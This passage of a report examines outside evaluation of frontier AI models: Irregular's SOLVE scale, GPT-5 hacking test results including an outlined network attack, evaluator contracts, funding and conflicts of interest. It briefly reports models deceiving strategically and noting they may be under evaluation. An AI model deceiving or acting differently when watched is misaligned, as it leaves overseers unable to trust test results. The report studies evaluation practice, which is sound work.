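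CVSS also has a different history from SOLVE. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US government, commissioned it, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has maintained it since 2005. A FIRST working group drafts revisions, and FIRST invited public comments before releasing version 4.0 in 2023. People who object to a rule in CVSS can therefore complain to FIRST, and the companies whose products are scored do not control the text.

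This public process hasn't made scoring reliable. Snyk's *Scoring security vulnerabilities 101*, a guide from a security company, cites an academic study in which participants correctly answered only 57% of questions about scoring. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several public systems for ranking flaws and found that they prioritized different flaws. These differences are between systems, not between people using the same one, but they do suggest that flaws are hard to score whoever writes the rules. Researchers can find these problems with CVSS because the flaws and their scores are public, whereas outsiders can't rescore Irregular's private challenges.

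### Whether SOLVE is an open standard

Irregular calls SOLVE an "open standard", which is fair in one sense. The firm has published the method and a calculator, so a rival could already use SOLVE to score challenges. The licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit Irregular and share their version on the same terms. When Irregular released SOLVE, it asked for comments and wrote at length about the scale's weaknesses.

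Irregular lets others use SOLVE freely but does not share control of it. The firm wrote the scale on its own and decides what goes into the next version. It has set out no procedure for balancing the interests of those affected, reaching a consensus or hearing appeals, all of which the US legal definition of a standards body requires. When Irregular extended the scale, it showed the draft to "a select group of partners" before sharing it with everyone else. SOLVE is better described as an openly licensed private method that at least one major developer has used.

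Other researchers have written their own scales. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, a 2025 paper, rates how hard a flaw is to detect, exploit and repair. Some of its levels depend on facts that others can check. A flaw gets 2 for detection if an automated scanner finds it, for example, so two scorers who disagree could run the scanner. SOLVE relies more on experts' judgment of complexity, which suits unusual challenges better but leaves more room for disagreement.

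### Irregular's guidance on designing tests

SOLVE is part of a larger body of advice from Irregular, which published a three-part series on test design in October 2024. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends starting with the decision the test should inform, then choosing which abilities matter for it, then setting thresholds, and only then writing challenges. The Claude 4 tests fell short of this advice because Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold for the scores to meet.

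The series also covers practical choices in test design. Capture-the-flag tests suit narrow skills such as finding flaws, while simulated networks can test a whole attack. Question-and-answer tests are usually not enough to measure offensive ability. False leads make a challenge harder for a language model, and changing some details at random helps show whether the model has memorised the answer. Irregular advises designers to estimate how long a set of tests will stay useful, which was good advice given what happened to Cybench. It also asks them to decide whether they are measuring the total risk from a model, the increase over what attackers can already do with other tools, or the risk that remains if the safeguards hold, because each requires different tests.

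Irregular says it uses some of this material to advise customers. In March 2025 it added a framework for turning test results into levels of capability. One firm can therefore supply a developer with the challenges, the difficulty scale and the method for interpreting the results. This is convenient and keeps the parts consistent, but if the firm has misjudged what makes an attack hard, the same mistake may run through all of them. Irregular offers its guidance and SOLVE as reasons to trust its evaluations, but these are only as persuasive as the outside checks on them. The licence for the guidance is stricter than SOLVE's and does not allow others to publish adapted versions or use the guidance commercially.

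### The case for quick private methods

Irregular had a reasonable case for going ahead alone. CVSS couldn't measure a challenge's difficulty, because it rates a flaw rather than the whole task of finding and exploiting it with the information a solver has. Challenge authors usually chose the difficulty labels themselves, and one might label "hard" what another would label "medium". With a set of written questions, critics can at least see why a challenge got its score and dispute a particular answer.

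Speed also matters because models improve quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out only seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and according to Irregular, the best models went from solving almost none of Cybench to nearly all of it in about two years. A committee that took three years to agree on a difficulty scale might well have finished after the challenges had stopped being useful, and developers had to make release decisions in the meantime.

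But this argument supports using a private scale early much more than it supports leaving the scale unchecked once developers rely on it. Irregular could publish the component scores for challenges it has retired. A second firm could also rescore a sample of the private challenges under a confidentiality agreement, and neither check would have delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

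## What a citation in a system card shows about the evaluator

On 17 September 2025 Irregular announced that investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures had put $80 million into the company. Irregular gave no valuation in its press release, but it reported annual revenue in the millions and declared that its work "already shapes industry standards". The first evidence it offered was that OpenAI had cited its evaluations in system cards. Irregular posted a similar list of achievements on its website, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* contains a third. The lists don't match:

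| Subject | Irregular's website | Irregular's press release | Sequoia Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI system cards | o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 | "GPT-4 o3", o4-mini, GPT-5 | GPT-4, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 |
| British government | works with Irregular on vetting models' cyber abilities | uses SOLVE | uses SOLVE |
| Google DeepMind | cited Irregular and used its platform | cited Irregular | works "side-by-side" with Irregular |
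| Paper with RAND | helped set the global policy agenda | helped shape Europe's policy discussions | guides policy across Europe |

### Which claims hold up

The website correctly lists three OpenAI models, but they account for only two system cards because o3 and o4-mini share one, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. GPT-4 does not belong on the list. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for it before Irregular existed, and the testers thanked in its card are individuals. One of the unnamed cyber experts could in principle have joined Irregular later, but the card would still not be citing the firm.

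The mistake probably began with a missing comma. There is no model called "GPT-4 o3", and both Sequoia and SiliconANGLE turned the phrase into two models. (SiliconANGLE also described one investor, Ofir Ehrlich, as head of the energy group E.ON SE, but the press release names the company as Eon.) GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so including it makes Irregular's record with OpenAI look about two years longer than it is.

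The claim about SOLVE is confirmed for Anthropic but not for the British government, with which Irregular's website claims only a partnership.

Irregular also cited two joint papers. One, written with Anthropic, is about confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to hide data from the rest of a machine even while the machine processes it. Irregular says this would protect both model weights and users' data. The other, written with RAND, is about the theft and misuse of models. Co-authorship is decent evidence that these organisations respect Irregular's staff, but much weaker evidence that Irregular influences policy. Neither Irregular nor Sequoia names a European rule or decision that the RAND paper affected. The Anthropic paper also makes Irregular a research partner of a company whose models it tests, which matters when judging its independence.

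The claim about Google DeepMind varies by version. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including to disagree with them. Using Irregular's platform would show more reliance on the firm than a citation does, but Irregular left that claim out of the press release.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the GPT-5 test

A system card can still tell readers a lot about an evaluator's work. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI described Irregular, then still called Pattern Labs, as having tested three kinds of skill: evading detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting flaws. The model had 50 turns at each challenge and attempted each one several times. OpenAI had published results from the same kinds of test for o3 and o4-mini:

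| | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, average success | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Network attacks, average success | 29% | 25% | 49% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, average success | 29% | 34% | 35% |
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The GPT-5 figures are for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering. The clearest gain is in network attacks. On Medium challenges, GPT-5 did slightly worse than o4-mini, a smaller and older model.

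Both cards have 36 challenges, but the GPT-5 set has one fewer Easy challenge and one more Medium one. Irregular may have replaced a challenge or moved one from Easy to Medium, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. If Irregular moved one that GPT-5 solved, this would account for GPT-5's entire lead over o3 on Medium challenges. Counting all 36 avoids that problem, provided the challenges were otherwise the same, and gives 23 solved for each of the older models and 25 for GPT-5.

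OpenAI describes one challenge in detail. Its simulated network had a web server, a client computer holding the flag, a proxy (which relays the client's traffic) and a shared storage drive. The client regularly read the proxy's address from the drive, connected to the server through that proxy, and sent files the server requested as proof of identity. Anyone on the network could open the drive, which also held the client's logs and the key for issuing the network's security certificates.

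GPT-5 first attacked the client directly and failed. It then found the logs, worked out the client's routine, and made a certificate that let its own machine pass as the server. Finally, it changed the proxy address on the drive to its own, waited for the client to connect, and asked for the flag instead of the usual file. o3 had not solved this challenge. A security professional can judge from the description how hard the task was, and may notice that it depends on someone having left a master key on an open drive. Readers have no such description of the other 35 challenges.

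In the system card, OpenAI names the model Irregular tested but doesn't date the version or say whether it still refused requests. The same card reports that SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received one version dated 13 July and a "helpful only" version dated 26 July. The first refused every request in SecureBio's tests of multi-step tasks, while the second did very well on some of them. Irregular used techniques meant to bring out the model's full ability, but a reader can't tell whether refusals lowered the score.

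METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks and could read the model's written reasoning in some tests. Apollo Research also had limited access to the reasoning. OpenAI gives no equivalent details about Irregular's access, such as how long it lasted.

**Payment.** OpenAI doesn't mention payment in its description of the test. Irregular wrote that OpenAI had asked for the evaluation but didn't say whether OpenAI paid for it. OpenAI probably did, because the developers of the most advanced models currently choose and pay for their own evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). For GPT-4, some payment details became public through the Financial Times (2023), which found that most of the testers it interviewed had earned about $100 an hour for 10 to 40 hours of work.

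OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models fell below its threshold for high cyber risk. It supported this with its own capture-the-flag and network tests, and listed only those in its overview of cyber evaluations. Irregular had reached a compatible conclusion, that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI may well have taken this into account, but there is no sign that it changed the decision. Similarly, the o3 card reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided neither model had reached the threshold, and the reasons OpenAI gave came from its own tests.

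The two sets of tests disagreed on one point. OpenAI found that GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 at hacking, while Irregular found that it had improved. Such differences make a second opinion useful, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this one, but it didn't discuss the reason. OpenAI's tests also showed that a smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was noticeably better than the main model at attacking simulated networks, but Irregular's published results cover only the main model.

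Outside tests had no guaranteed place in the decision. OpenAI's safety framework provides for them only if the company thinks a release "warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for its commitment to having outsiders replicate its evaluations. Outside tests can also come too late. METR pointed out in the GPT-5 card that some of the risks it studied arise when a developer uses a model internally or when somebody steals it. If METR had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would have passed before it received access.

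A developer's summary can also differ from the evaluator's. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported Irregular's view that o3 would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. On its own website, Irregular concluded that neither o3 nor o4-mini would be a significant danger in the hands of attackers. This claim is broader because it covers both models and isn't limited to attackers of a particular skill level. Irregular also referred readers to SOLVE for an explanation of "hard", but OpenAI's summary of the test didn't.

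### Who runs and funds the tests in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for advanced models to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were the developers' own. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, an average of 2.2 per card, compared with 4.7 internal ones. The GPT-5 card, which includes tests by four outside organisations, therefore has more outside evaluations than the average card.

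The same outside evaluators test models from different developers. Brundage and colleagues list METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of the small group of specialised private evaluators, and all four tested GPT-5. SecureBio appears again in the contents of OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, alongside the US government's CAISI. When one evaluator runs the same tests on several companies' models, the results are easier to compare. But a flaw in its method can affect several system cards, and readers may mistake repetition for independent agreement.

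Some of these evaluators receive money from developers they help to evaluate. The mapping also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the funding. Some overlap is inevitable with few evaluators and few funders, but the funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. Two evaluators that take no money from developers may still depend on the same donor, and a change in that donor's priorities could weaken both.

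Shared funders also create a political problem. The commentator Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators get their money from the same sources as policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. Opponents can then portray the campaign as one grantee lobbying for another's income. For-profit evaluators are open to a similar charge. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and in the evaluation company Gray Swan. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it.

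The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, a serious limit that its researchers acknowledge. Missing information could distort the results in either direction. If developers omit outside tests from their cards, the true outside share is higher than 32%. If evaluators keep fees confidential, developers pay for more of the outside work than the mapping shows. Counting evaluations also reveals little about their depth, since METR's three weeks with GPT-5 might count the same as an afternoon's test.

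It can also be hard to tell whether a test is internal. OpenAI itself ran some of the biology tests in the GPT-5 card, but used questions written by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, or developed with the firm Gryphon Scientific. When SecureBio made its virology test harder by allowing more than one correct answer per question, OpenAI followed its recommendation and reported the new version. This change in OpenAI's reporting is better evidence of influence over a developer's methods than a list of citations.

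### What evaluation reports leave out

The gaps in OpenAI's description of Irregular's test are common. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. It scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine points, and the average was 0.86. Scores were highest for explaining the evaluation's limitations (1.30), what was tested (1.25) and how (1.15). They were lowest for the access and resources available to the evaluator (0.35) and for what the paper calls integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluator was chosen and who paid.

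Only 3 of the 20 reports gave any detail about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly described arrangements for the people whose performance was compared with the model's and included little about the evaluators. Seven reports specified the evaluator's resources, such as the type of access, computing power or time. Twelve gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three covered their background. No report stated when its findings would go out of date.

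Outside evaluators were no more open than developers about their own possible conflicts of interest. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero for integrity, and the only three papers that scored above zero were by developers. These scores don't mean that the outside evaluators had worse conflicts. METR, for example, explains its funding elsewhere, but someone who read only the evaluation would not learn about it.

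The survey was small, its scale was coarse, and the researchers chose the reports by hand. They also measured how much a report disclosed, not how good the evaluation was, so an excellent test with a brief write-up would score badly. But the scoring doesn't easily explain the very low figure for integrity, because a report needed only minimal information to get a 1.

Interviews with ten people in the field suggested that some evaluators omitted information because they ran out of time, or because they thought the technical details were enough for readers to judge quality. Fuller reporting would take more time, which could be a burden for a small organisation. There was also little outside pressure to disclose more. Of 21 laws, policies and other governance documents that Staufer and colleagues checked, 8 required or recommended disclosure about integrity and only 2 about access and resources.

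The interviewees added that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and previous work. This helps explain why Irregular put its citations at the top of the list for investors and customers. If OpenAI uses a firm twice, it probably found the firm competent or useful. But OpenAI is the client, or at least the host, and it may value speed, discretion and convenience as well as rigour. Its decision to invite Irregular back therefore gives outsiders very little evidence about whether Irregular would report an unwelcome result.

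### Whether developers use alarming results as publicity

Leicht argues that developers can benefit from frightening results, because evidence that a model is dangerous is also evidence that it is capable. If an evaluator finds that a model can plan and scheme, this supports OpenAI's claim to be close to human-level AI. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in a system card. Evaluators also have a reason to go along with this, because a headline about a model behaving badly attracts almost as much attention if it happened in 1% of runs as in 50%.

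The two OpenAI cards fit this argument only in part. OpenAI published Irregular's finding that GPT-5 was a better hacker than o3, but also that it solved no Hard challenges and would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The argument would explain very little if the first finding counted as publicity because it advertised progress and the others because they reassured regulators, since almost any result would then count. The card also includes METR's remark about receiving access too late, and it's difficult to see what OpenAI gained commercially from printing that.

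One reply to Leicht is that publication informs the public whatever the motive. If OpenAI had kept Irregular's results private, outsiders couldn't have compared them with OpenAI's own tests or noticed that the two disagreed. Leicht accepts that evaluations provide "vital insights" into what models can do, and a company's liking the attention doesn't make a finding less accurate.

This reply works well for a single result but less well for a whole system card, because a developer that chooses which results to publish can mislead people without printing anything false. For example, readers can't tell whether the outside test of gpt-5-thinking-mini is missing because Irregular never tested that model or because OpenAI left the results out. A list of every outside test the developer commissioned, including unpublished ones, would answer that question without revealing anything useful to attackers.

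Leicht also worries that people will get used to alarming results that have no consequences. If a developer releases a model despite a warning and nothing bad happens, opponents of regulation can cite the episode when a more serious warning comes. Leicht would like evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation from either the evaluator or a neutral body, which could be anything from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it. Leicht also wants evaluations to make clear whether the concern is about the present model or about where the technology is heading.

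Evaluators might reasonably resist making public recommendations about whether to release a model, since they would have to go beyond measurement and decide how much risk is acceptable. A client could also stop hiring a firm that advised against a release. But a published recommendation would let readers check whether the developer had followed it. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports Irregular's opinion of how much the model would help an attacker, but does not report any advice from the firm about whether to release it.

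## Payment, confidentiality and approval in evaluators' contracts

The contract between a developer and an outside evaluator sets what the evaluator is paid, what it can see and what it can publish. Readers of a system card almost never see that contract. The most detailed public account seems to be OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), a post with contract excerpts in an appendix.

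### OpenAI's terms in 2025

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors through direct payment, subsidies for using its models (such as credits), or both. Some, including METR, decline. OpenAI presumably made Irregular the same offer, which makes it more likely that OpenAI paid for the GPT-5 test.

OpenAI never makes payment depend on the results, so an assessor earns the same whether it finds a model harmless or dangerous. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but only for the current contract. An assessor may still worry that an unwelcome result will lose it the next one.

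Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements. The excerpts require them to keep secret whatever they learn about OpenAI's business, products and research through the work, unless the information is public or they got it legitimately elsewhere. The contract's terms are confidential too, so an assessor would apparently need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee.

The assessor's own "work product" is also confidential. OpenAI doesn't define the term in the excerpts, but it presumably covers results and reports. The assessor can use its work product only for its work for OpenAI or for non-commercial research, publication and teaching. This could be a real constraint on a security firm. Suppose the firm finds a jailbreak while testing an unreleased OpenAI model and suspects that it also works on a rival's model. Read literally, the terms don't allow the firm to try the jailbreak in paid work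 for the rival unless OpenAI agrees.

The assessor needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check the facts. Results from unreleased models are confidential, and a version of a model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the planned publication date. Evaluators often test early versions that are never released, as ARC did with GPT-4, so some of their results may stay confidential even after the finished model comes out.

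One excerpt has looser confidentiality terms. Most duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, and the recipient may disclose what a law or court order requires. But it refers to a "Researcher" where the others refer to a "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different kind of agreement, and a commercial firm may not get the same terms.

### What the excerpts leave out

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and has cut some text from the start of the clause on publication. The excerpts list no fees and do not show which assessor signed which version.

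The most important omission concerns refusals. In the post, OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit refusals to those grounds, set a deadline for an answer or provide an appeal. Readers can't tell whether an assessor that OpenAI turned down could at least announce that it had a report it couldn't publish.

The excerpts also have no provision for warning third parties. If a test went wrong and affected an outside company, or if an evaluator found a danger that several developers shared, it isn't clear whom the evaluator could tell without OpenAI's consent. The exception for legal orders covers compelled disclosures, not voluntary warnings. Other parts of the contracts may address this.

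Anthropic, Google and Meta don't seem to have published comparable excerpts. Indirect evidence suggests that they pay at least some evaluators. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, and its *A Science of Scheming* lists tests for all three as well as for OpenAI. The three companies' terms on publication remain unknown. OpenAI has been more open than its competitors here, so the restrictions it has published don't show that its contracts are the strictest.

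### The pilots of November 2026

OpenAI has since accepted looser terms for some work. In September 2026 it published principles for outside assessors under which a developer would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Two months later it announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work inside OpenAI for a limited period. None of the four specialises mainly in hacking, as Irregular does.

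*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives fairly detailed terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. The reviewer, Transluce, is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if a removal has meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

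Apollo Research negotiated similar terms for its own pilot, in which six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

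These terms clearly improve on the 2025 excerpts, mainly because readers will learn when OpenAI has withheld something. The ban on results from internal models is a serious exception, since a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. There is no sign yet that OpenAI has extended the new terms to ordinary pre-release tests, such as Irregular's.

### The FrontierMath dispute

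A dispute about a mathematics benchmark had already shown what a confidentiality clause can hide. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its model o3 and reported a score of just over 25%. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

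OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch kept OpenAI's role from the public until the day of the o3 announcement, when it thanked OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark" in a new version of its paper. Epoch still didn't explain who owned the problems or could see them.

Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know either. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch had made contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email each other about the problems, in case they leaked. The contributors had followed these rules without knowing that one AI developer would receive most of their work.

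Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, asked before the November announcement, and got it only shortly before o3 appeared. But the contract was only partly to blame, because it had not stopped Epoch from telling contributors that some AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch had told only a few of them.

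The secrecy also made the o3 score harder to judge. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several people on LessWrong pointed out that the problems could be useful to OpenAI even without training on them. A developer that can run a test whenever it likes can try it on many experimental models and keep the methods that score best. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen, which Epoch was still preparing.

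Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, though OpenAI would still own the problems and see the questions. Epoch's *Funders* now lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The list gives dollar amounts for most large donations but none for the developers' contracts, and Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

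OpenAI's excerpts, published ten months after the dispute, still classify contract terms as confidential. An evaluator that wants to be open about its funding would be wise to get written permission to disclose it before signing.

### How a conflict of interest could affect a security test

FrontierMath misled people even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody falsified a score. A conflict of interest could likewise affect a security test without anyone falsifying a result. Some of the conditions for this are documented in Irregular's case, but there is no public evidence that they have changed any of its findings.

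A developer that chooses its evaluators can end up with lenient ones even if all of them are honest. Suppose five firms test a model, and the two with the strictest methods report the most danger. If the developer rehires only the other three, its next system card will show three firms in agreement. OpenAI chooses its assessors, and in the Transluce pilot individual staff also need its approval. It hasn't explained why it picked Irregular, so any claim that it wanted a lenient firm is speculation. Irregular's finding that GPT-5 had improved at hacking, when OpenAI's own tests found little change, is some evidence against that claim.

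Evaluators may also fear losing a client. Very few companies train the most advanced models, so Irregular has few potential clients of that kind. Losing one could cost the firm fees and weaken its pitch to other customers, because Sequoia Capital presents "unprecedented access" to the leading developers as one of Irregular's main advantages. However, Irregular's income from each developer is not documented, and the $80 million from investors should make it easier for the firm to withstand a dispute with one of them.

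Apollo Research's record suggests that an unwelcome finding doesn't always end a relationship. In May 2025 it reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other advanced model it had studied. Anthropic published the finding and had Apollo test Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months later. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's list of its system-card work runs to October 2026 and includes no later Anthropic model. Apollo doesn't say why, and the reason could be innocent.

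Whoever controls a test's scope and time can weaken it without altering the results. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. The model rarely misbehaved, but in 41–51% of samples it mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A less careful evaluator might have reported the low rates without this caveat.

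OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that its cybersecurity testers had worked with models both with and without safety mitigations, so refusals probably didn't lower GPT-5's scores in Irregular's tests. Readers still don't know how long Irregular had to test the model or who set the limits of the test.

Even evaluators working inside a company depend on it for access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilots fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not on an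 approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Control of publication is the best documented of these conditions for Irregular. OpenAI lists the firm's GPT-5 assessment among the reports published after OpenAI reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. It is not known whether OpenAI asked for changes. It may not have needed to, because a firm that knows its client will read the draft can leave out harsh criticism, perhaps without quite noticing. Such an omission would leave no record, so outsiders can only infer it.

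An evaluator may also sell defences or advice to the company it tests. Sequoia Capital says Irregular develops defences as well as running attacks, and reports that customers credit it with designing safeguards and drawing up compliance standards. There is no public evidence that Irregular has graded a safeguard it designed itself. A firm that did so might be slow to find fault with its own work. The conflict can also work against the developer, because an evaluator that sells defences might exaggerate a danger in order to sell the remedy.

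Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has an even closer relationship with OpenAI. Its work in the pilot is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but outside readers of Goodfire's findings would still want to know about the offer.

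### The developers' case

Developers have good answers to some of these concerns. Evaluations need funding because skilled security researchers are expensive. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, so FrontierMath might have been smaller or later without a developer's money. An evaluator that refuses such money usually depends on donors instead. OpenAI says it offers compensation because the field must be well funded and sustainable.

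Confidentiality is also useful because a report on a model's hacking ability might contain a working exploit, a way around the safeguards or details of an unreleased product. Delaying publication gives the developer time to fix the problem before attackers hear of it. Evaluators often want secrecy for the same reasons. Apollo Research starts every new project at its highest level of privacy, and staff have to justify sharing more. But these reasons apply much more to exploits than to fees. It is hard to see how an attacker could use the fact that OpenAI paid for a test, or the amount it paid. A right to request redactions, as in the 2026 pilots, would also protect most of the secrets that a right to refuse publication protects.

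The other main argument is that reputation keeps evaluators honest. If a firm skews a result and the truth comes out, its opinion becomes worthless to every client. Developers can also gain from taking criticism seriously. OpenAI invited outsiders to review its safety tests for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and changed its methods in response to their recommendations. It then published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others.

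The FrontierMath case partly supports this argument, since Epoch apologised and changed its practice once people found out. But they found out because a contractor complained in public. A failure can damage an evaluator's reputation only if outsiders discover it, and they are less likely to do so when the challenges are private and the client approves the report.

### How Apollo Research is organised and funded

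Apollo Research has tried to manage these conflicts while still charging for its work. It mainly studies "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It started in 2023 as a project under a nonprofit sponsor and relied heavily on donations. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $2,178,700, having already supported Apollo in June 2023. Coefficient Giving is also Epoch's largest listed donor. Apollo earned some of its early income from contracts, including one to develop deception tests for the British government's institute.

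In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its tests was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, and nine other investors joined, including Juniper Ventures and Macroscopic Ventures. Apollo didn't say how much it had raised. Donations still fund some of its governance work and research.

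Apollo reserved one of the three seats on its board for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. One director can't outvote the other two, so the seat's value depends partly on whether Kokotajlo would make a disagreement public.

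Apollo Research's conflict-of-interest policy, which covers individual jobs, bars work where the pay depends on the outcome, and grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a developer may not work on evaluations of that developer. These rules are stricter than anything in OpenAI's contract excerpts, which cover the assessor's duties to OpenAI but not its independence.

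Apollo has published only some details of its policy. These cover the sale of other services less fully, and include no rule about selling software to a company while evaluating its models. Apollo once advised an AI company, which it didn't name, on the part of the company's safety policy that dealt with deceptive models. It now also sells software for monitoring AI agents, through a product team separate from its researchers. It is giving priority to companies at the forefront of building or using such agents, which could include the developers whose models it tests.

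## Written standards for evaluators, August 2025 to July 2026

Developers and outside evaluators have mostly negotiated their contracts one at a time, without a common standard. Between August 2025 and July 2026, developers, evaluators and governments published documents on how outside evaluation should work. The documents are voluntary and cover rather different topics. Several omit the most contentious questions, such as who pays and who decides what the public can read.

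### Who wrote the documents

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published the developers' version of these standards in August 2025. It sorts outside assessors' work into confirmation (checking the developer's own tests), robustness (testing by a different method) and supplementation (lending expertise). An assessor doing confirmation might rerun only the tests where the model fell just below a danger threshold. Confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, but a model close to one might also need robustness work of the kind METR and Apollo Research do.

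The report leaves the timing and depth of all this to the developer. It also lets the developer's own staff do some of the robustness work if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, by contrast, Brundage and colleagues judge internal audit departments too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own.

Evaluators have also written a standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum, including METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio. Irregular is not among them. The paper also reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

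*Frontier AI Auditing* followed in January 2026. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run OpenAI's policy research team and now heads AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI is another founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum. None of the paper's 48 authors listed an affiliation with a developer of the most advanced models, but several work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These evaluators could gain work or influence if developers followed the paper's recommendations.

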